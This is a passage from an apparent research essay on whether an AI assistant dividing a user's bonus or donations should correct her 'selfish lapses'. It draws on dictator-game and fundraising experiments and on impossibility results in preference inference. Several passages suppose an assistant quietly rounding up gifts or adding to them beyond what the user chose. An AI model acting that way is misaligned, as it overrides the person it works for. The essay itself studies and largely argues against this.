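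Now suppose the assistant explains the rounding and tells her it would have cost $20 last month. She agrees, with a limit of $25 a month and the right to stop at any time. The food bank gets the same $20, but it is now her gift because she chose the rule. The arrangement resembles Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme in which employees commit in advance to saving part of their future pay rises. Dworkin's second condition is no longer met, and Cholbi also holds that consent negates paternalism. He says the same of rational persuasion, so the assistant could even argue that she should give more, as long as it left the decision to her.

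An assistant that mentions the rounding in a monthly statement and lets her opt out falls between these cases. If she does nothing, she may agree, or she may not have read the statement. Dworkin discusses the claim that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she knew about it, and it would then stop working. If most users switch off the rounding as soon as the assistant explains it plainly, their earlier silence was not agreement.

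Consent covers only what the user agreed to. If she lets the assistant round up her donations to a food bank, that does not show that she wants her colleague to get more of her bonus. Her consent also counts for less if the assistant asked for it in front of her colleagues or alongside photographs of hungry children. It can go out of date too, for instance if she loses her job.

A defender of idealised altruism might say that the user would have agreed if she had thought about it. Dworkin describes a view on which interference is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. People might accept compulsory seat belts, for example, because they know they give too little weight to the future. Such hypothetical agreement is useful when nobody can ask the person concerned, as with the unconscious patient, but an assistant can usually ask its user.

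In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a bystander who shares no language with him cannot warn him. On the view that Dworkin calls soft paternalism, the bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, but must let him go if he does. By the same reasoning, an assistant that suspects the team leader chose $300 through an oversight could delay the transfer and ask her, but it should send the $300 once she confirms the figure.

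## Do people give less than they would endorse giving?

An assistant that follows its user's own standard would raise her gift only if she would endorse giving more than she gives now. If she already gives as much as she would endorse, the extra $100 for her colleague reflects someone else's standard. If she gives more than she would endorse, the assistant would lower the gift. The case for accurate forecasts also assumes that gifts show how much people want to give. Economists have tested that assumption by changing the circumstances in which people give.

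### When dictators can also take

In the standard dictator game, the dictator can give money or keep it. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, also let some dictators take money. He put University of Maryland students in two rooms and gave everyone $5, plus another $5 to those in the dictators' room. In the baseline version, dictators could pass on any part of the second $5. In two other versions, they could also take money from the recipient, up to $1 in one and up to $5 in the other. In the last version, they could again take up to $5, but dictators and recipients had first earned their money by handling a charity's mail for half an hour.

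| What dictators could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift | Recipient's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

The average gift falls partly because a selfish student who gives nothing in the baseline would take money if the rules let her. Her taking lowers the average without any change in her preferences.

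The fall in the share of givers is harder to reconcile with fixed preferences. Under the logarithmic formula, a dictator gives in the baseline only if her weight on others is above one third, because the recipient already holds $5 of the $15. Such a person has no reason to stop giving when the rules also allow taking, since taking would move her further from the division she likes best. The share of givers should therefore have stayed near 71%, but it was 10% when dictators could take up to $5, which would imply that only 10% of those students had a weight above one third. Different students played each version and the groups were small, but both falls were statistically significant.

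List suggests that the option to take changes the social norm. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but it looks restrained when they can also take. In the give-only version, the experimenter who has just handed them $5 also seems to be asking for a gift. List calls this explanation speculative because his experiment could not isolate the mechanism. In every version, many students stopped short of the most selfish choice. When the money was earned, 66% neither gave nor took.

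Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, had already found that the option to take can reverse people's generosity. He considers two explanations. Gifts may be an artefact of the experiment, with participants doing what they think they are supposed to do. Or people's opinion of an option may really depend on the other options available. Bardsley thinks the data favour the first explanation. If he is right, the average gift of about 30% in standard games overstates how much people want to give to strangers. If the second is right, the weight people give to others varies with the kind of situation, so an assistant can't infer a single weight that applies to all of them.

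The team leader's "actual" generosity may likewise depend on how she sees the $1,000. She might share it much more freely if she thinks of it as a windfall for the team than as her own pay. A bonus is more like List's earned money than like the cash in most dictator games.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber (2007) let dictators avoid learning how their choice would affect the recipient. Option A paid the dictator $6 and option B paid $5. In one version, the recipient got $1 from A and $5 from B, so the dictator could give up $1 to get the recipient $4 more. The other version swapped the recipient's payments, so A was better for both. Dictators did not know which version they were in, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% chose without finding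 out.

Ignorance alone does not show that these people were avoiding an obligation. If the dictator knows that her interests conflict with the recipient's, the logarithmic formula (with dollar amounts in place of shares) tells her to choose B when

a·ln(5) > (1 − a)·ln(6/5)

Someone whose weight on others is above about 0.10 should click, because the information is free and could change her choice. Someone with a lower weight would choose A either way, so she has no use for the information. The 44% could therefore simply have been selfish.

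This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Kuang and colleagues found that dictators were significantly less generous when they could leave the outcome uncertain than in a separate treatment where they knew from the start that giving up $1 would help the recipient. So some people kept the dollar when they could avoid learning whether giving it up would help, though they would have given it up if they had known it would.

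Later experiments confirmed that many people behave this way. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, chose not to learn the consequences. The rate ranged from 16% to 73% and depended strongly on small details of the design. In a 2014 experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look, and it was lowest when they saw the payoffs unless they declined. Some Norwegian samples and some donation experiments showed no effect. Grossman and Hua add that inattention may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance, in which case those participants were not looking for an excuse.

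Grossman and van der Weele attribute deliberate ignorance to people's concern for their self-image. In their experiments, many people looked at the other person's payoffs only after making an ethical choice, and some paid to stay ignorant. Those who paid presumably suspected that knowing the payoffs would oblige them to act.

This behaviour has two possible explanations, which call for opposite corrections. Perhaps the person would endorse giving up the dollar and avoids the information so that she can keep it without feeling bad. Her choice is then a selfish lapse, and an assistant that followed her own standard would give more. Or perhaps she does not accept the obligation and dislikes being made to feel it, in which case the gift she would have made with full information departs from her standard. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, because they recorded what people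 chose and not which choice they would have defended a week later.

### Paying to leave the game

A person who gives because she wants the recipient to have money should not pay to prevent the gift. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether givers would do this. Forty participants at Carnegie Mellon University, acting as dictators, each decided how to split $10 with a stranger, who would then read the instructions and learn what had happened. Before the stranger learned anything, the researchers unexpectedly offered each dictator the option to take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game.

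By the usual economic standards, nobody should accept $9 to leave. A selfish person does better by staying and keeping all $10, and someone who cares about the recipient can stay, keep $9 and give $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators left, including nine who had planned to give something. In a second round with 21 dictators, nine left. Over the two rounds, 17 of the 43 people who had decided to give took back their gift and paid $1 to do so.

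The second study also included a private version of the game. The recipient never learned that anyone had divided money, and any gift arrived as an extra payment with a thank-you note for taking part. Only one of 24 dictators left this version. If people had left the other version because the decision was stressful, or because they assumed the experimenter wanted them to, they should have left the private one too. Dana and colleagues conclude that people were avoiding what the recipient would expect of them.

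They express this with a simple model, adapted from other economists' work on tipping. A dictator who gives m dollars when she thinks the recipient expects e has the utility

U = 10 − m − s·|e − m|

where s is her sensitivity to the recipient's expectations. Suppose e is $5. Giving $5 leaves her with a utility of 5 and giving nothing with 10 − 5s, so she gives $5 if s is above 1 and nothing if it is below. If she leaves, the recipient expects nothing and her utility is 9. This beats giving $5, and it also beats staying and giving nothing if s is above 0.2.

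According to this model, everyone who gives only to meet expectations would leave. Since 26 of the 43 givers stayed, most of them probably also cared about the recipient or about sticking to their own decision. People in the private game, where nobody could expect anything, still gave an average of $1.79. This was less than the $2.67 average in the same study's ordinary game, but the difference was not statistically significant.

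The drop in giving when dictators could leave quietly gives a rough idea of how much of the giving was reluctant. Across the two rounds, dictators planned to give $2.49 on average. If those who left count as giving nothing, the average falls to about $1.54, a drop of about 38%. Under the logarithmic formula, the average weight on others falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

Dana and colleagues also found a hint of the opposite problem. In interviews after the experiment, some participants (the paper does not report how many) said that keeping all $10 was what one ought to do and what others expected. The researchers suggest that such people may be "reluctantly selfish", meaning that they would prefer to give but hold back because they think selfishness is normal. The experiment offered them no way to act on such a wish, because the only new option was to leave with the money.

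### Donors who would rather not have answered the door

Students dividing $10 may behave differently from people who give their own money to charity. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) studied real donations. In 2008, fundraisers went to 7,668 households near Chicago to collect for either a well-known local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few residents had heard of.

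In the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, 3,166 households had no warning of a fundraiser's visit. Another 3,432 found a flyer on the door the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and 1,070 got a flyer with a box they could tick to decline it. Warned people should be home more often if they enjoy giving, and less often if they give because they hate saying no.

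More people avoided the fundraiser than sought them out. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. That share was 9% lower with the plain flyer and 23% lower with the tick-box flyer, counting the 12% of households that ticked the box as not opening. The plain flyer did not reduce donations. The tick-box flyer reduced the share of households that gave to the hospital by 28%, from a baseline of 7%, and the share that gave to the other charity by 40%, from a baseline of 5%.

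Almost all the missing donations were of $10 or less. Donations above $10 rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. This suggests that people who gave larger sums wanted to give them, while many who gave small sums did not. It also seems unlikely that those who avoided the fundraiser wanted to give but were too busy to talk, because only one household in the whole experiment gave by post or online.

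The researchers then estimated how much discomfort people feel when they refuse a fundraiser face to face. Refusing the hospital felt as bad as losing $3.75, and refusing the unfamiliar charity felt as bad as losing $1.44. In their model, this discomfort shrinks steadily with each dollar given and disappears once the gift reaches an acceptable amount. People can therefore care about a cause and still give more to it than they would like.

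To see how this works, take a donor who gets 4·ln(1 + g) dollars' worth of satisfaction from giving g dollars. Her next dollar brings her 4/(1 + g) of satisfaction, so without pressure she stops when that equals the dollar it costs:

4/(1 + g) = 1, so g = $3

Now let $10 be the acceptable amount. If giving nothing costs her $3.75 in discomfort, each dollar she gives also spares her 37.5 cents of it. She therefore keeps giving until the satisfaction from the next dollar has dropped to 62.5 cents:

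4/(1 + g) = 0.625, so g = $5.40

The satisfaction formula and the $10 are invented, but the example shows why it would be wrong to divide donors into those who care and those who give under pressure. This donor would happily give $3, and pressure adds another $2.40.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that most donors gave more than they would have liked, and that half of them would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser. On average, a fundraising visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off and raised $0.24 after costs. The researchers stress that these results concern extra, unsolicited requests. A household that gives nothing at the door may already support other charities because it believes in them, and the experiment does not show whether those gifts are too large or too small.

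"Would have liked" is also weaker than "would endorse on reflection". Someone who ticks the box on a busy evening may later think she ought to give more to children's hospitals. But her donation at the door is no evidence that she thinks so, and an assistant that learned from her donations would overestimate how much she wants to give.

### What people rate as appropriate

If gifts partly reflect other people's expectations, researchers need to measure those expectations separately. The usual method comes from *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013). Participants read a description of a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The researchers pick an action and pay a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating. They then convert the ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and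 1, and take the action with the highest average as the norm.

The bonus turns the task into a coordination game, in which players do best by all giving the same answer, whatever their own views. Niszczota and Antoniou used this method and found that the British norm is an equal split. This was the most common choice, though only about 40% of participants marked it as the most appropriate.

Krupka and Weber found that concern for these norms, together with concern for money, predicts how sharing changes from one version of the dictator game to another. People also give each concern a fairly constant weight across experiments. A person's sensitivity to norms may therefore be more stable than her generosity, which would help explain List's results.

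In a simple version of the idea, a dictator's utility is the money she ends up with plus n times the average rating of her choice, where n is what a one-point better rating is worth to her. Let n be $2. In List's baseline she starts with $10, and a gift of $2.50 leaves both players with $7.50. If that gift has a rating of 1 and giving nothing has a rating of −0.6, her options are worth

- gift of $2.50: 7.50 + 2·(1) = 9.50
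- no gift: 10 + 2·(−0.6) = 8.80

so she gives. Now she may also take $1, which people rate at −1. If giving nothing looks better by comparison and its rating rises to 0.2, the values become

- gift of $2.50: 7.50 + 2·(1) = 9.50
- no gift: 10 + 2·(0.2) = 10.40
- taking $1: 11 + 2·(−1) = 9.00

and she keeps her money. The ratings are invented, but nothing about the dictator has changed between the two games. An observer who used the logarithmic formula would conclude that her weight on others had fallen.

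People give about 31% in standard games, 19 points less than the norm of 50%. The ratings behind that norm do not measure anyone's own standard, so the gap does not prove that people fall short of theirs. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2014), Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the norms were stable across the three groups. Dictators and recipients would presumably prefer different divisions, so their agreement suggests that the method measures what people think others approve of. For the same reason, it cannot show what any of them wants to give.

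The dictators who paid to leave illustrate the difference. Many of them had planned to give, so they probably knew what the recipient would think fair, but they preferred to avoid that standard rather than meet it. A person can rate the equal split highly and still strongly wish not to give.

### Praise for others and plans for oneself

People may also sincerely admire conduct they do not want for themselves. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2016 study of self-driving cars by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people agreed that a car should sacrifice its driver if this would save more lives, but were unwilling to own a car that would do so.

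A person can favour a rule for everyone without wanting to follow it alone, so unwillingness to buy such a car isn't necessarily hypocritical or selfish. If all cars worked this way, each person would accept some risk as a driver and gain some protection from other people's cars. An owner who bought one while others did not would take on the risk without the protection.

The same is true of bonuses. Two team leaders at the same company might each expect to receive the $1,000 in one year and to be the colleague in the next. Both could support a rule that everyone splits equally, since each would give away $500 and get $500 back, without endorsing giving $500 in a company that has no such rule. An assistant that treated a user's support for the rule as her endorsed trade-off would overstate what she wants to give without it. She may also admire people who give half while thinking that she is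 free to give less, as some of the moral views discussed earlier allow.

Saying that one would like to be more generous is weak evidence too, because people can say it without giving anything up. A binding commitment made in advance would be stronger evidence, like an employee's commitment to put part of a future pay rise into a pension. If many people used such commitments to give more, this would support the view that they see their ordinary choices as too selfish.

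Grossman and Hua describe two studies, one by Moradi and one by Kandul and Ritov, in which some participants avoided information about payoffs to commit themselves to acting generously. Someone who fears that a large personal gain would tempt her can choose the generous option without learning what she would give up. People more often avoid information so that they can act selfishly. Grossman and Hua say that avoiding it to be generous is rare and often disappears after small changes in wording or incentives.

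Commitments to give less seem easier to find than commitments to give more. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, a dictator who pays $1 to leave has made sure that she cannot give. In DellaVigna and colleagues' experiment, a household that ticks the box to avoid a visit has protected itself from its own reluctance to say no. But the comparison is unfair in one respect, because neither experiment let people commit to giving more. The experiments could therefore detect people who give too much by their own standard, but would mostly have missed people who give too little.

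### Which way the evidence leans

For small gifts made in front of someone who expects them, the evidence leans towards people giving more than they want to. The strongest evidence comes from donations of up to $10 at the door and from dictator games, where about 40% of the players who had planned to give paid to take back their gift. If an assistant studied only such gifts and then adjusted its user's giving upwards, it would be adding to an amount that pressure had already inflated.

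There is little sign of either problem among people who give larger sums. Donations above $10 did not fall much when households could avoid the fundraiser, and most dictators kept to their planned gifts when they could have opted out. These givers may still endorse giving more than they do, but neither experiment measured this.

Upward correction is most plausible for people who give nothing, since in a standard game they cannot give any less. Some of them may be content to be selfish, as dictators in the wiggle-room game who put little weight on others would be. Others may be reluctantly selfish, or may have avoided learning something that would have led them to give. Nobody has shown how large these groups are.

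This gives little support for treating GPT-4's optimistic forecasts as an idealisation by default. Those forecasts would add about $118 to the gift from a $1,000 bonus. By the earlier calculation for uniform additions, adding $118 reduces the average squared error only if users endorse giving at least $59 more, on average, than they give now. Counting every paid exit in the experiments by Dana and colleagues as an endorsed choice would put the average endorsed gift about $95 below the planned one on the same scale. That would overstate the case for giving less, because a quick decision to take $9 hardly counts as reflection and the recipients were strangers rather than colleagues. Still, the experiments give no reason to expect that people give $59 less, on average, than they would endorse giving.

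People may also endorse gifts they make under pressure. The team leader may be glad that her colleague's expectations keep her generous, much as someone might be glad of a gym partner who would notice her absence. If so, removing the pressure would move her further from her own standard. An assistant that divides money out of the colleague's sight removes some of that pressure, so it cannot assume that her private choice reflects her values better than her public one.

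### An experiment on endorsed giving

None of these studies measured the trade-off people would endorse. A direct test would have to let people correct their giving up or down, with real money and enough time to think. It could run over several weeks with the same participants.

In the first week, each person would divide $10 several times. The recipient would know about the division in some rounds but not in others, and in some rounds the money would be earned. This would show how much each person's giving changes with the circumstances. Studies that assign different people to each version can show this only for groups.

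A week later, participants would see their own choices and could ask for further facts, such as how much the recipient had earned or what other people gave. They would choose the facts themselves because the endorsed trade-off depends on reflection under conditions that the person accepts. Each would then privately write a rule for dividing the next $10, which could set a gift above, below or equal to their usual one. They could pay 50 cents to make the rule binding, which would separate people who mean to change from those who only like the idea.

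In the third week, the binding rules would apply to a random half of the divisions, and participants would decide the other half on the spot. Someone who usually gives $3, pays to fix her gift at $4, and then gives $3 again when she is free to choose has had a selfish lapse by her own standard. Someone who usually gives $3 but pays to fix her gift at $2 has been giving reluctantly. If someone declines to pay and still gives $3, the simplest conclusion is that she is content with that amount. Finally, participants would learn what each choice had brought the recipient and could revise their rules. A rule that people keep dropping or rewriting would not count as a settled standard.

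The experiment would ask separately for the judgments most easily confused with endorsement. Participants would guess the most common rating of each division, as in the Krupka-Weber method, and say which division they would admire in a stranger and which rule they would want everyone to follow. If these answers all favored $5 while the binding rules clustered around $3, that would be good evidence that people do not treat the norm or their own moral praise as a standard for their own giving.

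The main risk is that participants would write generous rules to impress the researchers. To limit this, the computer could carry out the rules without showing the researchers who wrote them, and the instructions could describe smaller and larger gifts in equally neutral terms. Rules for money that participants had earned would also be more relevant to a team leader's assistant than rules for money from an experimenter.

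Such a study need not be large to answer the question about averages. Suppose the difference between endorsed and usual gifts varies between people with a standard deviation of 25% of the sum. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shortfall of 5.9%, the point at which GPT-4's extra generosity would start to improve on people's usual gifts, researchers would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (25/5.9)² ≈ 141 participants

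where 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. They would need many more to learn which kinds of people endorse giving more and which endorse giving less.

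## Can an AI tell a selfish preference from a selfish lapse?

An assistant in everyday use rarely gets weeks of controlled experiments with its user. Mostly it sees what she gives. To correct her selfish lapses, it would have to split each gift into two parts that it cannot see:

observed gift = endorsed share − lapse

The lapse is positive when the team leader gives less than she would endorse and negative when she gives more, for instance under pressure. Suppose her gifts average 30.6%, like those in the dictator games. She may endorse giving that much, in which case she has no lapse. She may endorse 42.4%, the figure GPT-4 forecast, and fall short by 11.8 points on average. Or she may endorse 25% and give 5.6 points more because she hates to disappoint people.

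All three accounts predict the same gifts, so the assistant can't tell which is right by testing their predictions, however many gifts it records. It could predict the team leader's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong by $118 about how much of a $1,000 bonus she would endorse giving.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a planner p, the decision procedure that turns her wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π specifies what she does in every situation. Even an observer who knows the whole policy has to find the right planner and reward function among all the pairs for which p(R) = π.

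Every reward function R belongs to some such pair, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. Someone who wanted to give everything away and someone who wanted to ruin her colleague would both hand over $306 if their decision procedures produced that amount regardless of what they wanted.

That sounds absurd, and the natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, which takes only a short extra instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs come close to this limit, because a program can build each of them from the policy with a few more lines:

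| What the person wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows the policy regardless |
| Whatever she in fact does | She always picks the best option |
| The opposite of whatever she does | She always picks the worst option |

Suppose the team leader cares about her colleague and sometimes gives in to temptation. If we reverse both her preferences and her planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of what she wants, we get an account in which she wishes her colleague harm and is bad at causing it. This account predicts exactly the same gifts and is about as simple as the original, so an AI cannot use simplicity to tell even whether she wishes him well.

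Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but only as a conjecture, that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, and it would reflect judgements about rationality that vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked. Their proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account had the shortest code.

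The second row of the table is revealed preference in its most literal form. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an observer scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. These scores fit any behaviour perfectly and make all of it look optimal, but they are not the person's true rewards.

Treating every gift as endorsed therefore assumes something about the team leader's planner, just as adding 11.8 points does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge each other's lapses, so they must share some of these assumptions.

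Knowing how someone reached a decision could help. In one of the paper's examples, a poker player stays in with a hand that only one unlikely combination can beat, against an opponent who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning cards. Her choice fits both explanations. Seeing whether she calculated the odds or studied his manner would give an observer evidence for one of them, provided the observer understood what those steps meant.

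### Assumptions that could separate them

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person decides in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is not enough to tell whether the team leader has a selfish preference or a selfish lapse, because a constant lapse of 11.8 points fits every division she makes.

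They therefore added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal. For the team leader, this would rule out the malicious account, but it would also lead the assistant to favour a small lapse before it had seen any evidence about the lapse's size. The second is that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. If the team leader has confirmed that she meant to give $400 on three occasions when she gave $300, the assistant can estimate a lapse of $100 and apply it to similar gifts. This works only if her confirmations were sincere and she lapses by about the same amount on those gifts.

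Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated agents navigating a grid. Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that learned it planned less accurately than an exact method, and the resulting loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when the network was given some of the true goals.

An alternative is to specify the bias in advance, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did for temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still misjudge what they value.

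Their program allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so a larger k means future rewards are discounted more steeply. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The program evaluates many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and k, and gives more weight to those that make the observed choices more probable.

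In one test, a person chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a long detour to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought so. A version that didn't model temptation concluded that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The detour matters because someone content with doughnuts had little reason to take it. But a detour doesn't prove that the person was avoiding temptation. In another test, the program also considered that the person might have been walking to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

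A similar bias could affect giving. Suppose the team leader gets the money she keeps d days after deciding, and feels the satisfaction of her colleague's gain one day later. With a as the weight on others that she would endorse, the logarithmic formula becomes

U = (1 − a)·ln(1 − g)/(1 + kd) + a·ln(g)/(1 + k(d + 1))

and her best gift satisfies

g/(1 − g) = a/(1 − a) · (1 + kd)/(1 + k(d + 1))

If a is 0.424 and k is 0.67, the team leader gives 30.6% when she decides on the day she gets the money (d = 0) and 41.6% when she decides 30 days earlier. Someone without this bias who endorses giving 30.6% would give $306 of the $1,000 either way, whereas she would give $306 on the day and $416 if she decided early. Her lapse is detectable because its size changes with the delay.

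The $110 difference shows that timing affects her choice, but not which figure she would endorse. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as the person's preferences, which is plausible for doughnuts. For a bonus, though, someone could argue that generosity is easy when the money is a month away, and that she judges better when she can feel the cost. Evans and colleagues checked their program against human judgement and say that the field also needs other standards. Judges who admire generosity might see a lapse in any small gift.

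### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No assistant will model its user's biases exactly, so it matters how much small mistakes in that model distort the preferences it infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one about this.

A tiny error in the model of how a person behaves can lead to a huge error in the inferred goal. The paper proves this with a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the choices the observer happened to record. It describes such a case as unlikely in practice.

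The reassuring result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the data must point towards a single best estimate, with the fit getting steadily worse on either side. Let D measure how far the assumed model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, given her true goal, and let c measure how sharply the fit falls away. Then

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c)·D

The team leader's gifts provide a simple check of the bound. Suppose they vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the assistant assumes a lapse of 0.118 when she has none. Then c is 1/0.2² = 25 and D is 0.118²/(2 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.174, so the limit is 0.0139, or 0.118². The assistant's estimate of her endorsed share is therefore off by at most 11.8 points, the same size as its mistake about the lapse. A small mistake about the lapse causes only a small error in the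 estimate, but the bound does not help the assistant find out how large the lapse is.

Hong and colleagues set that problem aside by assuming that only one goal fits the data best. Under that assumption, their results were encouraging, as the inferred goal improved when the model of human behaviour did. They tested this with simulated biases and with a moon-landing game in which ten people provided demonstrations.

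Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that most real data fit more than one goal. They also reject Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two goals can have similar numbers and still rank a person's options in opposite orders. Using a measure based on those rankings, they prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate can make the inferred goal almost unrelated to the true one. A mistake about β, which represents how reliably the person picks the better option, doesn't have this effect.

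This is a worst case over a very wide range of possible goals, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the range might avoid it. They leave open whether the worst case holds for hyperbolic discounting. In the bonus example, where the goal is a single number, the error is moderate. If the assistant assumed a k of 0.4 instead of 0.67, it would infer from the $306 gift that the team leader endorses giving 38% rather than 42%.

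Assuming that people have no systematic biases is also risky. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a program inferred a biased person's goal far less accurately when it wrongly assumed the person made only random errors than when it knew about the biases. An assistant that mistakes a selfish lapse for a preference could be as wrong about the user as one that mistakes a preference for a lapse.

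### Errors that fade and errors that last

An assistant might overestimate how much the team leader would endorse giving because it starts with too generous an idea of people. More evidence corrects this kind of error, provided the assistant is right that she has no lapse. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0.424 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then sees 16 gifts that average 0.306, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its variance. The starting belief gets a weight of 1/0.1² = 100 and the gifts get 16/0.2² = 400, so the new estimate is

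(100 × 0.424 + 400 × 0.306)/500 ≈ 0.33

After 100 gifts with the same average, it would be 0.31.

Now suppose the assistant starts with an accurate idea of what she gives, 0.306, but wrongly assumes a lapse of 0.118. Its estimate of her endorsed share is 0.424 before the first gift, after 16 gifts and after 1,000. It cannot detect the error from the data, because it correctly predicts every average. It also becomes more confident in the wrong estimate. With the same standard deviations as before, the 95% margin around that estimate shrinks from about 9 points after 16 gifts to about 1 point after 1,000.

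An assistant that treats the lapse as unknown avoids this false confidence, but its starting beliefs always affect its estimates. Suppose it expects an endorsed share of 0.424 and no lapse, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. After it has seen enough gifts to know that the average is 0.306, it has a gap of 0.118 to explain. Because it was equally unsure about both numbers, it splits the gap evenly and estimates an endorsed share of 0.365 and a lapse of 0.059. The standard deviation for the endorsed share stays at about 0.07 however many gifts follow. Half of the original overestimate remains, and more gifts would remove it only if the assistant knew the lapse.

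Developers can tell which of these errors an assistant makes by showing it more gifts and asking for its estimate of the endorsed share. If the assistant started with too high an estimate but has no lapse built in, its estimate will approach the average gift. A fixed built-in lapse will instead keep the estimate 11.8 points above the average, whether the user gives 10% or 50%.

An AI's ability to tell a lapse from a preference also depends on whether the user's mistakes fade. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose badly at first but improve with experience. It proves that some methods can recover such a person's preferences in some cases, and that no method can guarantee this in others. If the team leader's first gifts were small because she did not know how much her colleague had contributed, her later gifts would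 be better evidence. But a lapse that she repeats every year looks just like a settled preference.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for people who misperceive how well things turn out. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. A biased user sees a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to succeed with probability

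uμ + v(1 − μ)

If u is 1 and v is 0.5, an option that works 40% of the time seems to the biased user to work 70% of the time. That user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time. Programs that saw only the users' choices could not tell the two apart and were right half the time.

Confirmation bias, which grows as the user becomes more confident in an option, is easier to expose if the observer can interfere. In simulations, Biechy and colleagues made an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it, while biased users explained the failures away and kept choosing it. Between 16 and 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart. The same test can fail when the bias is constant, and nobody has tried it on people. Biechy and colleagues say that so many forced failures would drive real users away, and that real systems should never fabricate outcomes.

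A selfish lapse is not a mistake in perception, but the comparison suggests that an assistant is unlikely to detect a lapse that is the same every time. If the lapse depends on circumstances, the assistant could vary them honestly. For example, it could ask the team leader for a figure a month ahead one year and on the day itself the next. It would still have to decide which of her answers to trust.

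With some training methods, developers make such a decision in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) covers training on human judgements of a model's answers, and assumes that people have true preferences which bias can hide. If developers applied this idea to giving and counted ordinary self-interest as a bias, they would build in an error that no record of gifts could correct.

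### What people say, revise and commit to

The obvious way to learn what the team leader would endorse is to ask her, but her answer brings in another unknown:

stated share = endorsed share + exaggeration

Suppose she says that $450 is the right amount and gives $306. The $144 difference is the lapse plus the exaggeration, and the assistant cannot tell how much comes from each. If neither is negative, her endorsed gift lies between $306 and $450. This range depends on assuming that she never gives more than she would endorse. If she gives partly because she hates to disappoint people, her endorsed gift could be below $306.

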